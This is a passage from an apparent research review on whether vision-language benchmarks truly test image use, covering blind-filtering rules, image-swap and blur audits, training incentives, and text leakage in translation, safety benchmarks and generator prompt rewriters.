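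The real models did better than random guessing. If their correct answers had been independent of each other, blind accuracies of 43.8%, 44.9% and 32.1% would have removed 1 − 0.562 × 0.551 × 0.679 = 79% of MicroVQA, close to the actual 77.0%. If the text had given all three models the answers to the same questions, the cut could have been as small as 44.9%. It seems more likely that the text helped a little on many questions, for instance by ruling out an option or two before the models guessed, than that it revealed the answers to a fixed set. The models' correct answers overlapped more on the other two benchmarks, where independent answers would have removed 82% and 85% and the actual cuts were 74% and 75%.

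Luck explains why the benchmark shrank better than it explains why scores fell. Removing half the questions at random would leave the average score about the same, so GPT-5.1's fall from 61.5% to 15.4% must come from a correlation between the questions it could answer without the images and those it could answer with them. Part of this correlation comes from answers the model got from the text, which B-Clean is meant to stop crediting. Part comes from difficulty, since questions that are easy without the image are often easy with it, and so the remaining questions are harder.

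B-Clean also creates a selection effect because it keeps only questions the model answered wrong without the image. If the model gives the same answer with the image, it is wrong again. This can push a score below what random guessing would earn. GPT-5.1's 15.4% is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, although with 240 questions the gap could still be chance. The cleaned score therefore doesn't measure the share of MicroVQA questions that GPT-5.1 can answer by using the image.

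B-Clean also removes many questions on which the image did help. With the images, GPT-5.1 answered about 641 MicroVQA questions correctly. About 37 of these were among the 240 questions that B-Clean kept, and it removed the other 604. GPT-5.1 had answered at most 456 of those 604 correctly without the image, so it got at least 148 right only with the image. B-Clean removed them because one of the Gemini models had answered them correctly without the image. By the same arithmetic, B-Clean removed at least 326 questions that Gemini 3 Pro got right only with the image, and kept about 56.

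Blind filtering tends to leave faulty questions in a benchmark. It removes questions that models answer correctly without the image, and a capable model will usually miss a question with a wrong reference answer whether or not it has the image. Yuan and colleagues' audit included 695 questions that none of 12 models could answer with the images, and reviewers found 27.8% of them defective. If B-Clean removes three quarters of a benchmark's questions, the remaining quarter probably has a higher share of faulty questions than the full benchmark did.

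### Other rules for dropping a question

Other teams use rules that depend less on a single lucky answer. Yuan and colleagues collected 40 blind answers to each question, eight from each of five models, and removed the question if more than 50% were right, or more than 80% for yes-or-no questions. This removed 9,465 of the 23,250 questions (40.7%).

Dang and colleagues tried the mildest rule, removing a question only if all five models answered it correctly without the image. This removed 497 of VMMU's 2,548 questions. If the models' correct answers had been unrelated, at most about 92 questions would have been removed, so the models clearly agreed on which questions could be answered from the text alone. Average accuracy with the images fell by only 3.9 points, from 66.8% to 62.8%, and the order of the five models didn't change.

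The DatologyAI team ran 27 open models on 33 datasets without the images and removed a question if enough models still answered it correctly. They set the limit separately for each dataset. For free-form answers, one correct model was usually enough. For multiple choice, they raised the limit to allow for guessing, typically to six models (a quarter of the 27, rounded down). They removed 54% of all the questions, including 72% of general questions about pictures and 16% of questions about diagrams and tables.

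Under both limits, lucky guesses remove more questions than the team intended. Nearly all of the general questions come from VQA v2, where the limit was one model. Many of its questions are yes-or-no, and any of those is removed as soon as one model answers yes and another answers no, because one of them must be right. With four options, 27 models guessing at random would average 6.75 right answers per question, and more than six would be right about 53% of the time.

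The next table compares the rules on the same imaginary benchmark, where every question has four options and needs its image, and the models guess independently at random.

| Source of the rule | Models run blind | A question goes if | Share removed in practice | Share that luck would remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asadi and colleagues | 3 | any model is right | 74–77% | 58% |
| The DatologyAI team | 27 | more than 6 are right | 54% | 53% |
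| Yuan and colleagues | 5, eight answers each | over half the answers are right | 41% | under 0.1% |
| Dang and colleagues | 5 | all 5 are right | 20% | 0.1% |

The figure for Yuan and colleagues is optimistic, because a model often repeats the same guess. If each model gave the same random answer all eight times, lucky guesses would remove about 10% of the questions, which is still far less than under B-Clean. Averaging over several models and several answers therefore better separates questions that can be answered from the text alone from those that models guessed correctly by luck. However, it keeps some questions that one model can answer without the image.

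The share of questions removed also varies widely between benchmarks. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) covers 43 benchmarks and uses a similar average with a cutoff of two thirds. It also removes questions that every model gets right with the image. Together, the two rules removed 30.0% of 386,324 questions, but none from 14 of the benchmarks and 78.3% from ScienceQA.

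Filtering usually lowers scores more than it reorders models. Yuan and colleagues compared 27 models before and after their full procedure, which also removes questions that are too easy or faulty. The average score fell by 20.3 points, but the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical order. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped the most, by four places. It was one of the five models used to pick the questions to remove, but the other four rose, fell or kept their place, so being used this way didn't consistently lower a model's rank.

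DatologyAI warns against giving much weight to such correlations. When the models range from very weak to very strong, even a random sample of the questions will put them in roughly the right order, so a high correlation doesn't show that the filter kept the right questions.

### A cleaned benchmark is clean only for the models that cleaned it

The main limit of B-Clean, as Asadi and colleagues acknowledge, is that its cleaned scores are relative and should not be compared with the score of a model that took no part in the cleaning. That model may answer some of the remaining questions without the image, which would raise its score. Adding it to the procedure means removing more questions and running every model again. Each added model also removes some questions by guessing them correctly. If ten models guessed at random among five options, the procedure would remove 89% of the questions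 in a perfectly sound benchmark.

Stronger models make the problem worse, as a text-only test on legal questions showed. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a multiple-choice set that its creators filtered until Claude Haiku 4.5, seeing the options but not the question, scored 20.4%. GPT-5.6, which had no part in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same items, also without the question. The creators tried several versions of the filter, and none worked against a stronger model.

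Models can also answer many MMMU-Pro questions without the images, although its creators used four text-only models to filter out such questions in 2024. The three models in Asadi and colleagues' test scored 45% to 50% without the images, more than three times the score expected from random guessing. Newer models know more, and the questions have been public since 2024, so some may have been in the training data. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend benchmarks that stay private or change regularly.

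## If a model scores well without the image, did it ignore the image when it had one?

A model that scores well in a blind run, where the image is removed, may still use the image when it has one. High blind accuracy shows only that the text can be enough to find the answer. Low blind accuracy shows that the text isn't enough, but it doesn't show that the model reasoned about the picture and the question together, because the picture alone may give the answer away.

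Researchers worked out both points on natural language inference, a text-only task. A model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Models that were given only the hypotheses scored well above chance, much as current models do on image questions when the image is missing.

### When the text alone could be enough

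Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether a model that could do without the premise actually ignores it. They trained RoBERTa, a language model, on a standard collection of sentence pairs. It scored 70% from the hypothesis alone and 91% with both sentences. They then took pairs that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labeled correctly, and rewrote the premise so that a different label became correct. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert," the original premise put the girl in a green field, and the new one put her in the Sahara.

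A model that ignored the premise would keep its old answer after the premise changed, and be wrong. The model given both sentences was right 76% to 90% of the time on five of the six kinds of change, but only 42% of the time when the premise changed from neutral to implying the hypothesis. So it used the premise in most cases, although it could often have predicted the label without it.

A model that, without the image, answers "yellow" when asked a banana's color may still answer "green" when given an image of a green one. Another model may answer "yellow" whatever the image shows. Both get the same score without the image, so evaluators have to change the image to tell them apart.

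### When the image alone could be enough

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed that a dataset can contain shortcuts even when models score low with part of the input removed. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. A with B meant "implies", A with F meant "contradicts" and A with D meant "neither". Every code word appeared with all three labels, so one code word alone doesn't reveal the label, but a model that reads both can score 100% without understanding either sentence.

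They found a milder case in real data. A language model scored 70.1% from the hypotheses alone and 74.6% when it also saw the last noun of the premise. Adding that noun corrected 15% of the pairs that the hypothesis-only model had got wrong. For example, the premise for the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" had "camera" as its last noun. In similar training pairs a child smiles at a camera, so "contradicts" was the right guess.

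A blind run doesn't test how a model uses the image when it has one. Madaan and colleagues tested this in one run of their shuffling design, which paired each image with a random question. They took the majority vote of three open models, with 8, 13 and 34 billion parameters. The answer options appear to have stayed with the image, so a model could choose the option that matched the picture without knowing the original question. In one of their examples, a model identifies a symbiotic relationship in a picture although the question is about something else.

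Given only the image, the models scored 41 points above the random baseline on MMBench. They also beat the baseline on SEED-Bench, TextVQA, MMVP, MMMU-Pro and MMStar, which came out of the 2024 study with the Nebraska question. Most of these benchmarks came from efforts to stop models answering from the text.

The text alone also raised scores considerably on some benchmarks. Given the right question with a random image, the models beat the baseline by about 35 points on AI2D, 26 on GQA (questions about objects and their relations in photographs) and 11 on MMMU.

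Only four of the 23 benchmarks needed both inputs together: MME, POPE, V* and a set of questions about COCO photographs. POPE and MME both ask yes-or-no questions, which in POPE are about whether a named object is in the picture. Both use the same pictures for questions whose answer is "yes" and questions whose answer is "no", so a model that uses only the question or only the picture does little better than guessing.

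Breaking the scores down by question type revealed more shortcuts. On the COCO questions, the text-only run was barely above chance overall but did much better on questions about objects' relative positions, perhaps because some arrangements are far more common than others. On ScienceQA, the text accounted for most of the accuracy on questions for grades 10 to 12. Q-Bench, a test of low-level vision, looked biased towards the image overall, although some of its categories could also be answered from the text. A benchmark that requires both inputs on average can therefore still contain questions that can be answered from only one.

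Whether it matters that a model can answer from the image and options without the question depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If the options are four animals and the picture shows a cat, the question is obvious from the options, but the model still has to recognise the cat. The 52 points that images added to GPT-4V's MMBench score can therefore reflect real vision. They are weaker evidence that the model can follow a question, because many items seem not to require it.

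### Testing whether image and text have to combine

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, devised a test of whether a model's score depends on combining the two inputs. The method, called EMAP, has three steps:

1. Run the model on every text with every image in the test set, including pairs that don't belong together, and record the score it gives each possible answer.
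2. Average these scores over all the images for each text, and over all the texts for each image.
3. For each original pair, add the text's average to the image's average, subtract the overall average, and choose the answer with the highest result.

The new predictions are the closest match to the model's behaviour that adding the scores of a text-only model and an image-only model could produce. If accuracy stays the same, the original model gained nothing from combining the inputs in any way beyond adding separate scores.

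Take two questions and two photographs, where 1 means that the model's score favours "yes" and 0 that it favours "no".

| | Photo of a red car | Photo of a blue car |
|---|---|---|
| Is the car red? | 1 | 0 |
| Is the car blue? | 0 | 1 |

Each question averages 0.5 over the photographs, each photograph averages 0.5 over the questions, and the overall average is 0.5, so EMAP gives every pair 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. These identical scores can't separate "yes" from "no". The original model answered all four pairs correctly, and its answers depended entirely on combining the question with the photograph.

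Hessel and Lee applied this to LXMERT, a 2019 model that chooses from a fixed list of answers. Its accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA v2 and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA. Always giving the most common answer scored 23.4% and 18.1%, so separate clues from the text and the image still added 17 and 23 points over that baseline.

EMAP made almost no difference on six of seven tasks that classify or rank social media posts from their text and image, and it lowered the score by 2.4 points on the seventh. On one of the sentiment tasks, a simple model that adds up text and image clues scored 76.1%, and a model that can interpret them together scored 80.9%. The stronger model still scored 80.7% after EMAP, so nearly all of its 4.8-point advantage came from using each input better separately.

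EMAP is hard to apply to current benchmarks. A test of 500 items takes 250,000 runs, and the model must score the same list of answers for every item, but most multiple-choice questions have their own options. The results are also specific to the model and dataset, and a better model might gain from combinations of text and image that this one missed.

### Swapping the image

To test whether a model uses an image, an evaluator can keep the question and supply a different image. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, replaced one part of the input with the same part of a random example and counted how often the answer changed. They used ten datasets, two of them with images. How much models relied on only part of the input depended mainly on the dataset. With more worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 became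 more accurate but less attentive to the full input, changing its answer less often when part of the input was replaced.

Replacing the image with a random one usually makes the question unanswerable, so a model may change its answer only because the image no longer fits the question. Chest X-rays allow a cleaner test because hospital datasets label which findings each image shows. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight open systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions, most of them about whether a finding such as pneumonia is present. When a system answered a question about a finding correctly, they tried two replacement X-rays. One came from another patient with the same label for that finding, so the right answer stayed the same. The other had the opposite label, so the right answer changed.

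The table gives each system's accuracy on the original questions and the share of its correct answers that changed after each swap.

| System | Input | Accuracy | Changed, same label | Changed, opposite label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | image only | 72.2% | 17.7% | 59.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | both | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | both | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | both | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
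| MedGemma-27B | text only | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | both | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | both | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | text only | 40.7% | 0% | 0% |

RAD-DINO's accuracy covers only the 1,852 questions about findings, because it can't read the sentences in the others.

LLaVA-Med-7B received the X-rays and answered "yes" to every question, so it ignored the image. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about equally often whether or not the finding had changed, so it reacted to the images but not to the findings in them. The other systems that received images changed their answers about two to three times as often when the finding changed as when it didn't, so their answers depended on the X-ray.

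These systems kept roughly half of their correct answers when the new X-ray made those answers wrong. A model may keep an answer because it isn't using the image or because it misreads the new one, and swapping the image doesn't show which. Misreading probably explains a good part of it, because RAD-DINO has no text to rely on and still kept 40% of its answers.

Accuracy would have been a poor guide to any of this. The text-only MedGemma-27B beat two systems that had the X-rays. It scored 91.8% on the 452 questions where the finding was always present, ahead of Gemma-4-26B, because it answered "yes" to most questions about findings. Always answering "yes" would have scored 100%. On a set of 80 such cases, LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% and three radiologists scored between 59% and 81%. On 200 cases split evenly between present and absent findings, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the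 systems scored 50% to 73%.

The audit also shows how a blind run can misclassify answers. Without the image, Qwen3-VL-32B kept 64.3% of its correct answers, which an evaluator might credit to the text. But it changed 48.4% of its correct answers when it saw an X-ray with the opposite label. The two shares add up to 112.7%, so for at least 12.7% of its correct answers, the text alone was enough, yet the opposite X-ray still changed the answer.

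Accuracy without the X-rays mostly reflected the models' default answer. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the X-rays with noise or a photograph of a cat, the three models that use both inputs answered "no" whenever they answered a question about a finding. Their accuracy therefore equalled the share of answered questions whose correct answer was "no". Gemma-4-26B often declined to answer, and for 1,562 of the cat photographs it said this was because there was no chest.

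The replacement X-rays came from different patients, so they also differed in other findings and in medical devices, and a model may have responded to those differences. The labels came from software that reads the radiology reports, and some are wrong. Each system got the same classification (uses the image, ignores it, or unstable) on questions from a second hospital's dataset.

### Hiding the relevant part of the image

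Changing the whole image shows whether a model uses it at all. Hiding a region can show whether the model uses the part the question is about. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred that part for six open models on POPE, MMVP and HallusionBench, which test whether models see what is in a picture. Software located the object named in the question and blurred only that region, but if it couldn't find one, Zhang blurred the whole image.

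Zhang compared the model's next-token probabilities before and after the blur using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. A sample counted as insensitive if the divergence was below 0.05. On a yes-or-no question, a drop in the probability of "yes" from 90% to 78% gives almost exactly 0.05, so smaller drops from 90% count as insensitive. By this measure, 40% to 97% of the samples were insensitive, depending on the model and the benchmark. The same samples tended to be insensitive across models.

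Zhang then tested whether the blur was lost before it reached the language model. For each model, Zhang trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell blurred images from clean ones using the image encoder's output. On 83 samples that Qwen3-VL-8B had been insensitive to, the probes were right 72% to 79% of the time, while the models' top answer changed on only 2% to 11% of samples. Zhang concludes that the encoder picks up the blur but the language model doesn't use it.

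The 66-to-71-point difference between those two figures overstates how much the model ignores the image. A probe that had learned nothing would still be right half the time, so it would score about 50 points above a model that never changed its answer. The probe also only had to detect the blur, and a model can do that without having a reason to change its answer, for instance because the rest of the scene makes the object obvious.

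In another of Zhang's checks, Qwen3-VL-8B's answers nearly always depended on something in the image, though often not on the region the software had picked out. Across 200 samples, the model was insensitive to blurring that region in 41.5% of cases, but to blurring the whole image in only 6%.

Low sensitivity didn't reliably predict mistakes either. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong on 10.5% of the least sensitive fifth of samples and on none of the most sensitive fifth. On MMVP, it was wrong on 15% of the least sensitive fifth and 25% of the most sensitive fifth.

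The chest X-ray audit included a similar test but identified the relevant region more reliably, using radiologists' markings. When Lotfinia and colleagues covered that region with a black rectangle, 34% of MedGemma-1.5-4B's correct answers changed, as did 30% of Gemma-4-26B's and 18% of Qwen3-VL-32B's. Covering an area of the same size elsewhere, usually the mirror position on the other side of the chest, changed 15%, 10% and 14%, respectively. The marked region therefore mattered more than the other area, though only slightly for Qwen3-VL-32B.

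A system can rely on the image and still change few of its answers when part of the image is covered. RAD-DINO uses only the image, yet covering the marked region with a rectangle changed only 6.3% of its correct answers. Two radiologists who read the covered X-rays changed 38% and 13% of their correct answers. Both had been told to judge from the rest of the image when the rectangle hid what they needed, and an X-ray often contains other evidence outside the marked region.

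### Text habits and invented images

Some models describe an image they never received, and others give the most likely answer. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mirage Probes* that these are two processes with the same visible result. They call the first textual bias, where the model answers from habits it learned from text, and the second a spurious image, where it builds an internal representation of a picture that isn't there and answers as if it had seen it. Rewriting questions to remove clues might stop textual bias but wouldn't necessarily stop a model from relying on a spurious image.

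They looked for signs of this in runs where the model did have the image. They labelled an answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image, and not mirage-like if the model said it couldn't answer without the image. They reworded each question up to four times to find pairs with the same image and nearly the same question but different labels. Then they trained linear probes to predict the label from the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing the input.

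The probes were right 57% to 75% of the time across two open models and three benchmarks, where guessing would score 50%. A simple classifier that saw only the words of the response scored 45% to 67%, which was 1 to 13 points lower in each case. A probe that used the difference between the activations with and without the image scored up to 97%. But the labels came from comparing the responses in those same two runs, so part of that accuracy comes from how the researchers defined the labels.

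The evidence for two separate processes comes from differences between the benchmarks. The probes usually did best on VQA-RAD, the radiology benchmark. GPT-5 mini judged that 98% of the VQA-RAD questions with mirage-like answers needed their image, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA. For one model, the correct answer was less likely on VQA-RAD when the prompt included the question than when it only asked "What is the answer?", but more likely on the other two benchmarks. Ben-Levi and colleagues infer that the model invents an image when the text doesn't give it enough information to answer.

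They present this as a hypothesis, since they didn't intervene on the activations to see whether the answers changed. The labels also have the same weakness as a blind run. A model can give the same answer with and without the image because it ignored the image, or because it guessed correctly without the image and read it correctly when it was provided.

### Why training can leave the image unused

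Training can produce a model that ignores images because the penalty for doing so is sometimes small. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, give a formal version of this argument. A standard training objective is cross-entropy loss, which is lower the more probability the model gives to the correct answer. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer, and let H be entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The lowest average loss that a model can reach is

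- H(A | Q) if it ignores the image, which is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the question is known
- H(A | Q, V) if it uses the image, which is the uncertainty that remains once both are known.

The penalty for ignoring the image is H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V). This difference is the conditional mutual information I(A; V | Q), the information the image adds about the answer beyond what the question gives.

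Suppose the answer to "What colour is the banana?" is "yellow" for 95% of the training pictures and "green" for the other 5%, and the picture always shows which. A model that ignores the picture does best by giving "yellow" a probability of 95% and "green" 5%, for an average loss of 0.29 bits. A model that reads the picture perfectly has a loss of 0. If the question is about a car that is equally often red, blue, black or white, the lowest average loss without the picture is 2 bits, about seven times as much. If the text already states the colour, a model can reach a loss of 0 without the picture, so training on that question gives it no incentive to use the picture.

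The result applies to the best possible models and doesn't show that real ones end up ignoring the image. Ahmed and colleagues argue that training favours text because the language model has already learned so much before training with images begins. The penalty also varies a lot. In their ten test domains, from chest X-rays to documents and video frames, the images raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 points. These gains are only a rough guide to the mutual information, but they suggest that the incentive to use the image is much stronger in some domains than in others.

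They also argue that how a model behaves without an image is a poor guide to what it does with one. Standard training data pairs each question with a suitable image, so the loss doesn't depend on what the model does when the image is blank, missing or wrong. In those cases, the model may answer about the image that such a question usually comes with. That could account for the high scores that Asadi and colleagues found without images, even in models that do use an image when they have one.

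Ahmed and colleagues tried to train models both to use the image and to decline when it is missing or wrong. They added a training term that, in theory, rules out a model that ignores the image. With that term alone, models still answered questions with blank or wrong images about as often as before, as expected if using an image and declining to answer without one are separate skills. They then trained the models directly on blank, similar but wrong, and unrelated images, with declining as the correct response. Across 15 training runs of a two-stage method that included this step, the share of such inputs that the models answered as if the image were valid fell from between 45% and 88% to between 3% and 18%. The models also began to decline some questions with valid images. One model did so for 3.5% to 25% of valid images, depending on the random seed used in training.

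## How can text do the work that a benchmark credits to the image?

A benchmark item gives the model a picture and some words, and both affect whether the answer is right. The wording is therefore a confound, and evaluators can't credit a good score to vision until they have controlled for it.

A blind run only partly controls for what the text gives away, because it measures the image's contribution under one wording of the question. Suppose an item asks the model to find someone in a photograph of a crowd and supplies a portrait of that person. The portrait adds little if the question mentions "the man in the yellow raincoat", however well the model recognises faces, but it is the only clue if the question says just "this man". Some benchmarks change the text and the image at once, as OmniCompass does when it replaces a player's shirt number with a reference image.

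Text can do the picture's work in four ways:

- It names the target, so the model doesn't have to recognise it in a picture.
- It leaks the answer, or whatever in the picture decides the answer.
- It spells out the procedure, including where to look and what to look for.
- A hidden step inside the system turns the picture or the task into text before another part produces the answer.

### Naming the target: photographs and their captions

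Machine translation provided an early controlled test of whether images help. Three rounds of a shared competition, starting in 2016, found that giving a system the photograph along with its caption did little or nothing to improve the translation. In *Probing the Need for Visual Context in Multimodal Machine Translation*, Caglayan, Madhyastha and colleagues (2019) suspected that the captions were the reason. The standard dataset, Multi30K, has short, simple captions such as "a lady in a blue dress singing", which already contain everything a translator needs.

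They removed words from the English captions, then trained and tested translation models on these captions. In one version they replaced every colour word with a placeholder, and in another they replaced the main nouns for things visible in the photograph. A third version kept only the first few words of each caption. For each version they compared a text-only model with models that also received the photograph. The table gives the results for French in METEOR, an automatic score of how closely a translation matches a reference translation.

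| English caption | Text only | With the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 70.6 | 70.7–70.9 |
| Colour words masked | 68.4 | 68.8–69.0 |
| Visible nouns masked | 50.5 | 53.9–54.7 |
| Only the first four words kept | 28.6 | 32.3 |

The row for nouns comes from a different test set, on which the text-only translator scored 75.9 with complete captions. With complete captions, the photographs made no significant difference. Masking the colours affects only about 3% of the words, so the overall gain there is also small. But in the 247 test captions that lost a colour word, the two best models produced the right colour 44.5% of the time, against 32.5% without the photograph. The gain grew as more words were masked. For "a young … in … holding a tennis …", the text-only translator described a boy in blue, while the model with the photograph correctly described a young woman in white.

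Caglayan and colleagues also checked that the content of the photographs produced the gain. When they masked the nouns and supplied the wrong photographs, scores fell by 6.5 to 9.7 points, ending below the text-only translator's. With complete captions, the wrong photographs lowered scores by 0.7 points. Models trained on mismatched photographs from the start did no better than the text-only translator, so having an extra input doesn't explain the gain.

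An evaluator who had used only complete captions could have concluded that these models can't use images. The experiment shows that models learn to use photographs when the words aren't enough. It doesn't show that a translator trained on complete captions would use the photograph when words are missing, because each version had its own training run.

*Good for Misconceived Reasons* (2021) reports a similar split. When the text was complete, the improvement over text-only translators came from regularisation, meaning that an extra input keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, whatever that input contains. The photographs themselves helped when the text was limited.

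Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Images Needed in Multimodal Machine Translation?*, sorted sentences by whether they need a picture. "The speed limit is 30" has no ambiguity. "He sat on the bank of the river" contains an ambiguous word, but the rest of the sentence settles its meaning. "He is holding a bat" needs the picture. The text resolved the ambiguity in 771 of the 2,013 ambiguous sentences (38%). Most of the sentences came from datasets built around ambiguity, so that share isn't typical of ordinary text, but an ambiguous word is still weak evidence that an item needs its image.

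### Leaking the answer: multimodal safety tests

Safety benchmarks for vision-language models pair a picture with a request and count how often the model refuses or gives a suitable warning. They are meant to test whether the model recognises danger when part of it is in the picture. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, found that the request usually revealed the danger, a problem they call visual safety information leakage. In one item, the picture shows gambling and the request mentions an online gambling site.

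To measure the leakage, they used a safety classifier, a model that labels content as safe or unsafe. They ran it on each picture and request together, and then on the request alone.

| Benchmark | Pair judged harmful | Pair and request alone both judged harmful | Share of harmful pairs that the request gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLSafe | 91.35% | 91.08% | 99.7% |
| JailbreakV | 65.36% | 65.00% | 99.4% |
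| SafeBench | 54.80% | 54.40% | 99.3% |
| HarmBench (multimodal) | 30.91% | 30.00% | 97.1% |

The measure is slightly broader than the definition. It would also count a harmful request next to an unrelated photograph as leakage, although the request describes nothing in the picture. In both cases, the model can refuse based on the text alone.

Leakage also distorts comparisons between training methods. Hu and colleagues tried seven ways of training LLaVA-v1.5-7B to be safer, four with text only and three with pictures and text. The simplest text-only method, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, raised the model's safety rate on SafeBench from 50.6% to 96.4%. The three methods with pictures raised it to between 96.4% and 99.2%. A developer could reasonably conclude that safety training doesn't need pictures.

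VLSBench contains 2,241 image-text pairs whose requests sound harmless on their own. One picture shows drugs and syringes, and the request is about getting fast results with "this equipment". GPT-4o rewrote harmful requests into neutral ones and filtered out any that still revealed the danger or had lost their meaning. On these pairs, LLaVA's safety rate was 6.6% before training, 14.0% after the same text-only training, and 21.3% to 35.5% after training with pictures. Text-only training had kept up on SafeBench partly because the requests there contained everything the model needed.

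The result was less clear for Qwen2-VL-7B. Even though the text didn't leak, its score rose from 13.8% to 67.4% with text-only training, compared with 78.4% with pictures. One possible reason is that training made the model more cautious in general. VLSBench contains only unsafe pairs, so a model that refused every request would score 100%.

Safety scoring also makes blind runs misleading. On a sample of 200 VLSBench pairs, the original Qwen2-VL-7B was safe 16.0% of the time with the pictures and 29.5% without them, an image contribution of −13.5 points. Removing the pictures also raised its outright refusals from 1.0% to 19.5%. A model may decline because it has no picture to discuss. A safety benchmark counts that as safe, whereas Croteau and Heffernan's school mathematics test counted it as wrong.

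### Spelling out the procedure: plans for where to look

Some vision-language models work on an image in steps. The model writes a short plan and a command to crop part of the image, a program returns the enlarged crop, and the model continues from there. Developers call this "thinking with images" and usually credit the crops for any improvement. Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, argue that most of the credit belongs to the text the model writes before the crop arrives, which they call a scaffold. For example, a plan to crop the lower-left region to inspect a handbag already specifies where to look and what to find.

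Gemini 3 Flash answered each of 1,000 questions under four conditions. The questions came from the training data of DeepEyes V2, a model that works with image crops. The scaffold contained the first stretch of reasoning and the crop commands, but not the commands' results, any later reasoning or the final answer.

| | Without the image | With the image |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 51.2% | 73.5% |
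| Question and scaffold | 73.1% | 79.4% |

The images add 73.5 − 51.2 = 22.3 points with the wording in the top row and 79.4 − 73.1 = 6.3 points with the wording in the bottom row, although the images, model and questions are the same. An evaluator who ran only the top row would report an image contribution of 22.3 points.

The four scores also allow a split of the total gain, which is 79.4 − 51.2 = 28.2 points:

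- Removing the image from the full input costs 79.4 − 73.1 = 6.3 points, the part unique to the image.
- Removing the scaffold costs 79.4 − 73.5 = 5.9 points, the part unique to the text.
- The remaining 28.2 − 6.3 − 5.9 = 16.0 points are redundant, because the model gains them from either input.

In percentages, the gain is 57% redundant, 22% unique to the image and 21% unique to the scaffold.

"Unique" here means only that the score drops by that much when one input is removed and the other stays. Like image contribution, it is a net figure, so 6.3 points doesn't mean that 6.3% of the questions could be answered only from the image. Given one input at a time, the model was right with the image and wrong with the scaffold on 10.7% of the questions, and the reverse on 10.3%. It was right in both cases on 62.8% and wrong in both on 16.2%. So at least one input was enough on its own for 83.8%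 of the questions, but the model scored only 79.4% with both. On at least 4.4% of the questions, adding the second input must have turned a right answer into a wrong one.

The split also does not separate out questions that need both inputs. The model misses these when either input is removed, so they count towards both unique parts and lower the redundant part by the same amount. If 2 points of the gain came from such questions, the image's own share would be 4.3 points, the scaffold's 3.9 and the redundant share 18.0. The 16.0 points are therefore the redundant gain minus any gain that requires both inputs.

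Information that is "unique to the text" may still have come from the picture, because a model wrote the scaffold after looking at the picture. The test shows that a few sentences can convey much of what the picture contributes, but a model had to see the picture to write them.

In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 65,000 examples with the returned crops, and another with a fixed line of text in place of each crop. Both copies still received the original picture. Averaged over six benchmarks, the copy with crops scored 69.8% and the copy without them 71.2%, so the crops weren't necessary. But neither copy beat the original model, which averages 73.9% when it answers directly without tools. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about systems that do benefit from cropping.

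A third experiment tested the parts of the scaffold separately, using 9,500 training examples. Models trained on the full scaffold averaged 73.1% over three benchmarks. Models trained on only the reasoning, which names the target and explains why it matters, averaged 66.3%, and models trained on only the crop commands, which give coordinates, averaged 61.8%. But on one benchmark of high-resolution images, the reasoning alone did as well as the full scaffold (72.1% against 71.5%), so knowing what to look for was enough there.

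### A hidden step: generators with a prompt rewriter

In each case so far, an evaluator could find the helpful text by reading the model's input or written steps. Some systems also write text that the evaluator never sees. Many image generators come with a prompt rewriter, a language model that reads the user's instruction and picture and writes a longer, more detailed prompt for the generator.

In November 2026, Chu, Shi and colleagues tested in *Pixel is All You Need* whether image and video generators can reason about text inside a picture. Each item is a picture of a card with a printed question and an empty answer box, and the generator has to return the same card with the answer filled in. Every item comes with the same text instruction, "Complete the task shown on the card", and a request to leave everything else unchanged, so the instruction can't reveal any answer.

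The six tasks range from answers that are fully visible on the card to answers that don't appear on it. The generator has to copy a string (200 items), apply an instruction to a word (216), choose a word from a short passage (300), answer a question about a scene of coloured shapes (400), do arithmetic (300) or recall a fact (579).

Each system first received only the card and the fixed instruction. Then a prompt rewriter used both to write a detailed prompt, which often contained the answer. For a question about the capital of Spain, such a prompt would include an instruction to write "Madrid" in the box. Finally, the researchers deleted only the answer from the detailed prompt.

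| Generator | Fixed instruction | Rewritten prompt | Rewritten prompt, answer deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Image-Edit | 0% | 20.4% | 0% |
| FLUX.3-klein | 0% | 83.4% | 0% |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | 0% | 86.0% | 0% |
| MiniMax-H3 (video) | 1.4% | 98.3% | 0% |

The rewriter solved the problems, and these generators differed in how reliably they drew the answers they were given. A leaderboard that listed only the middle column would wrongly appear to rank the generators by how well they solve problems in pictures.

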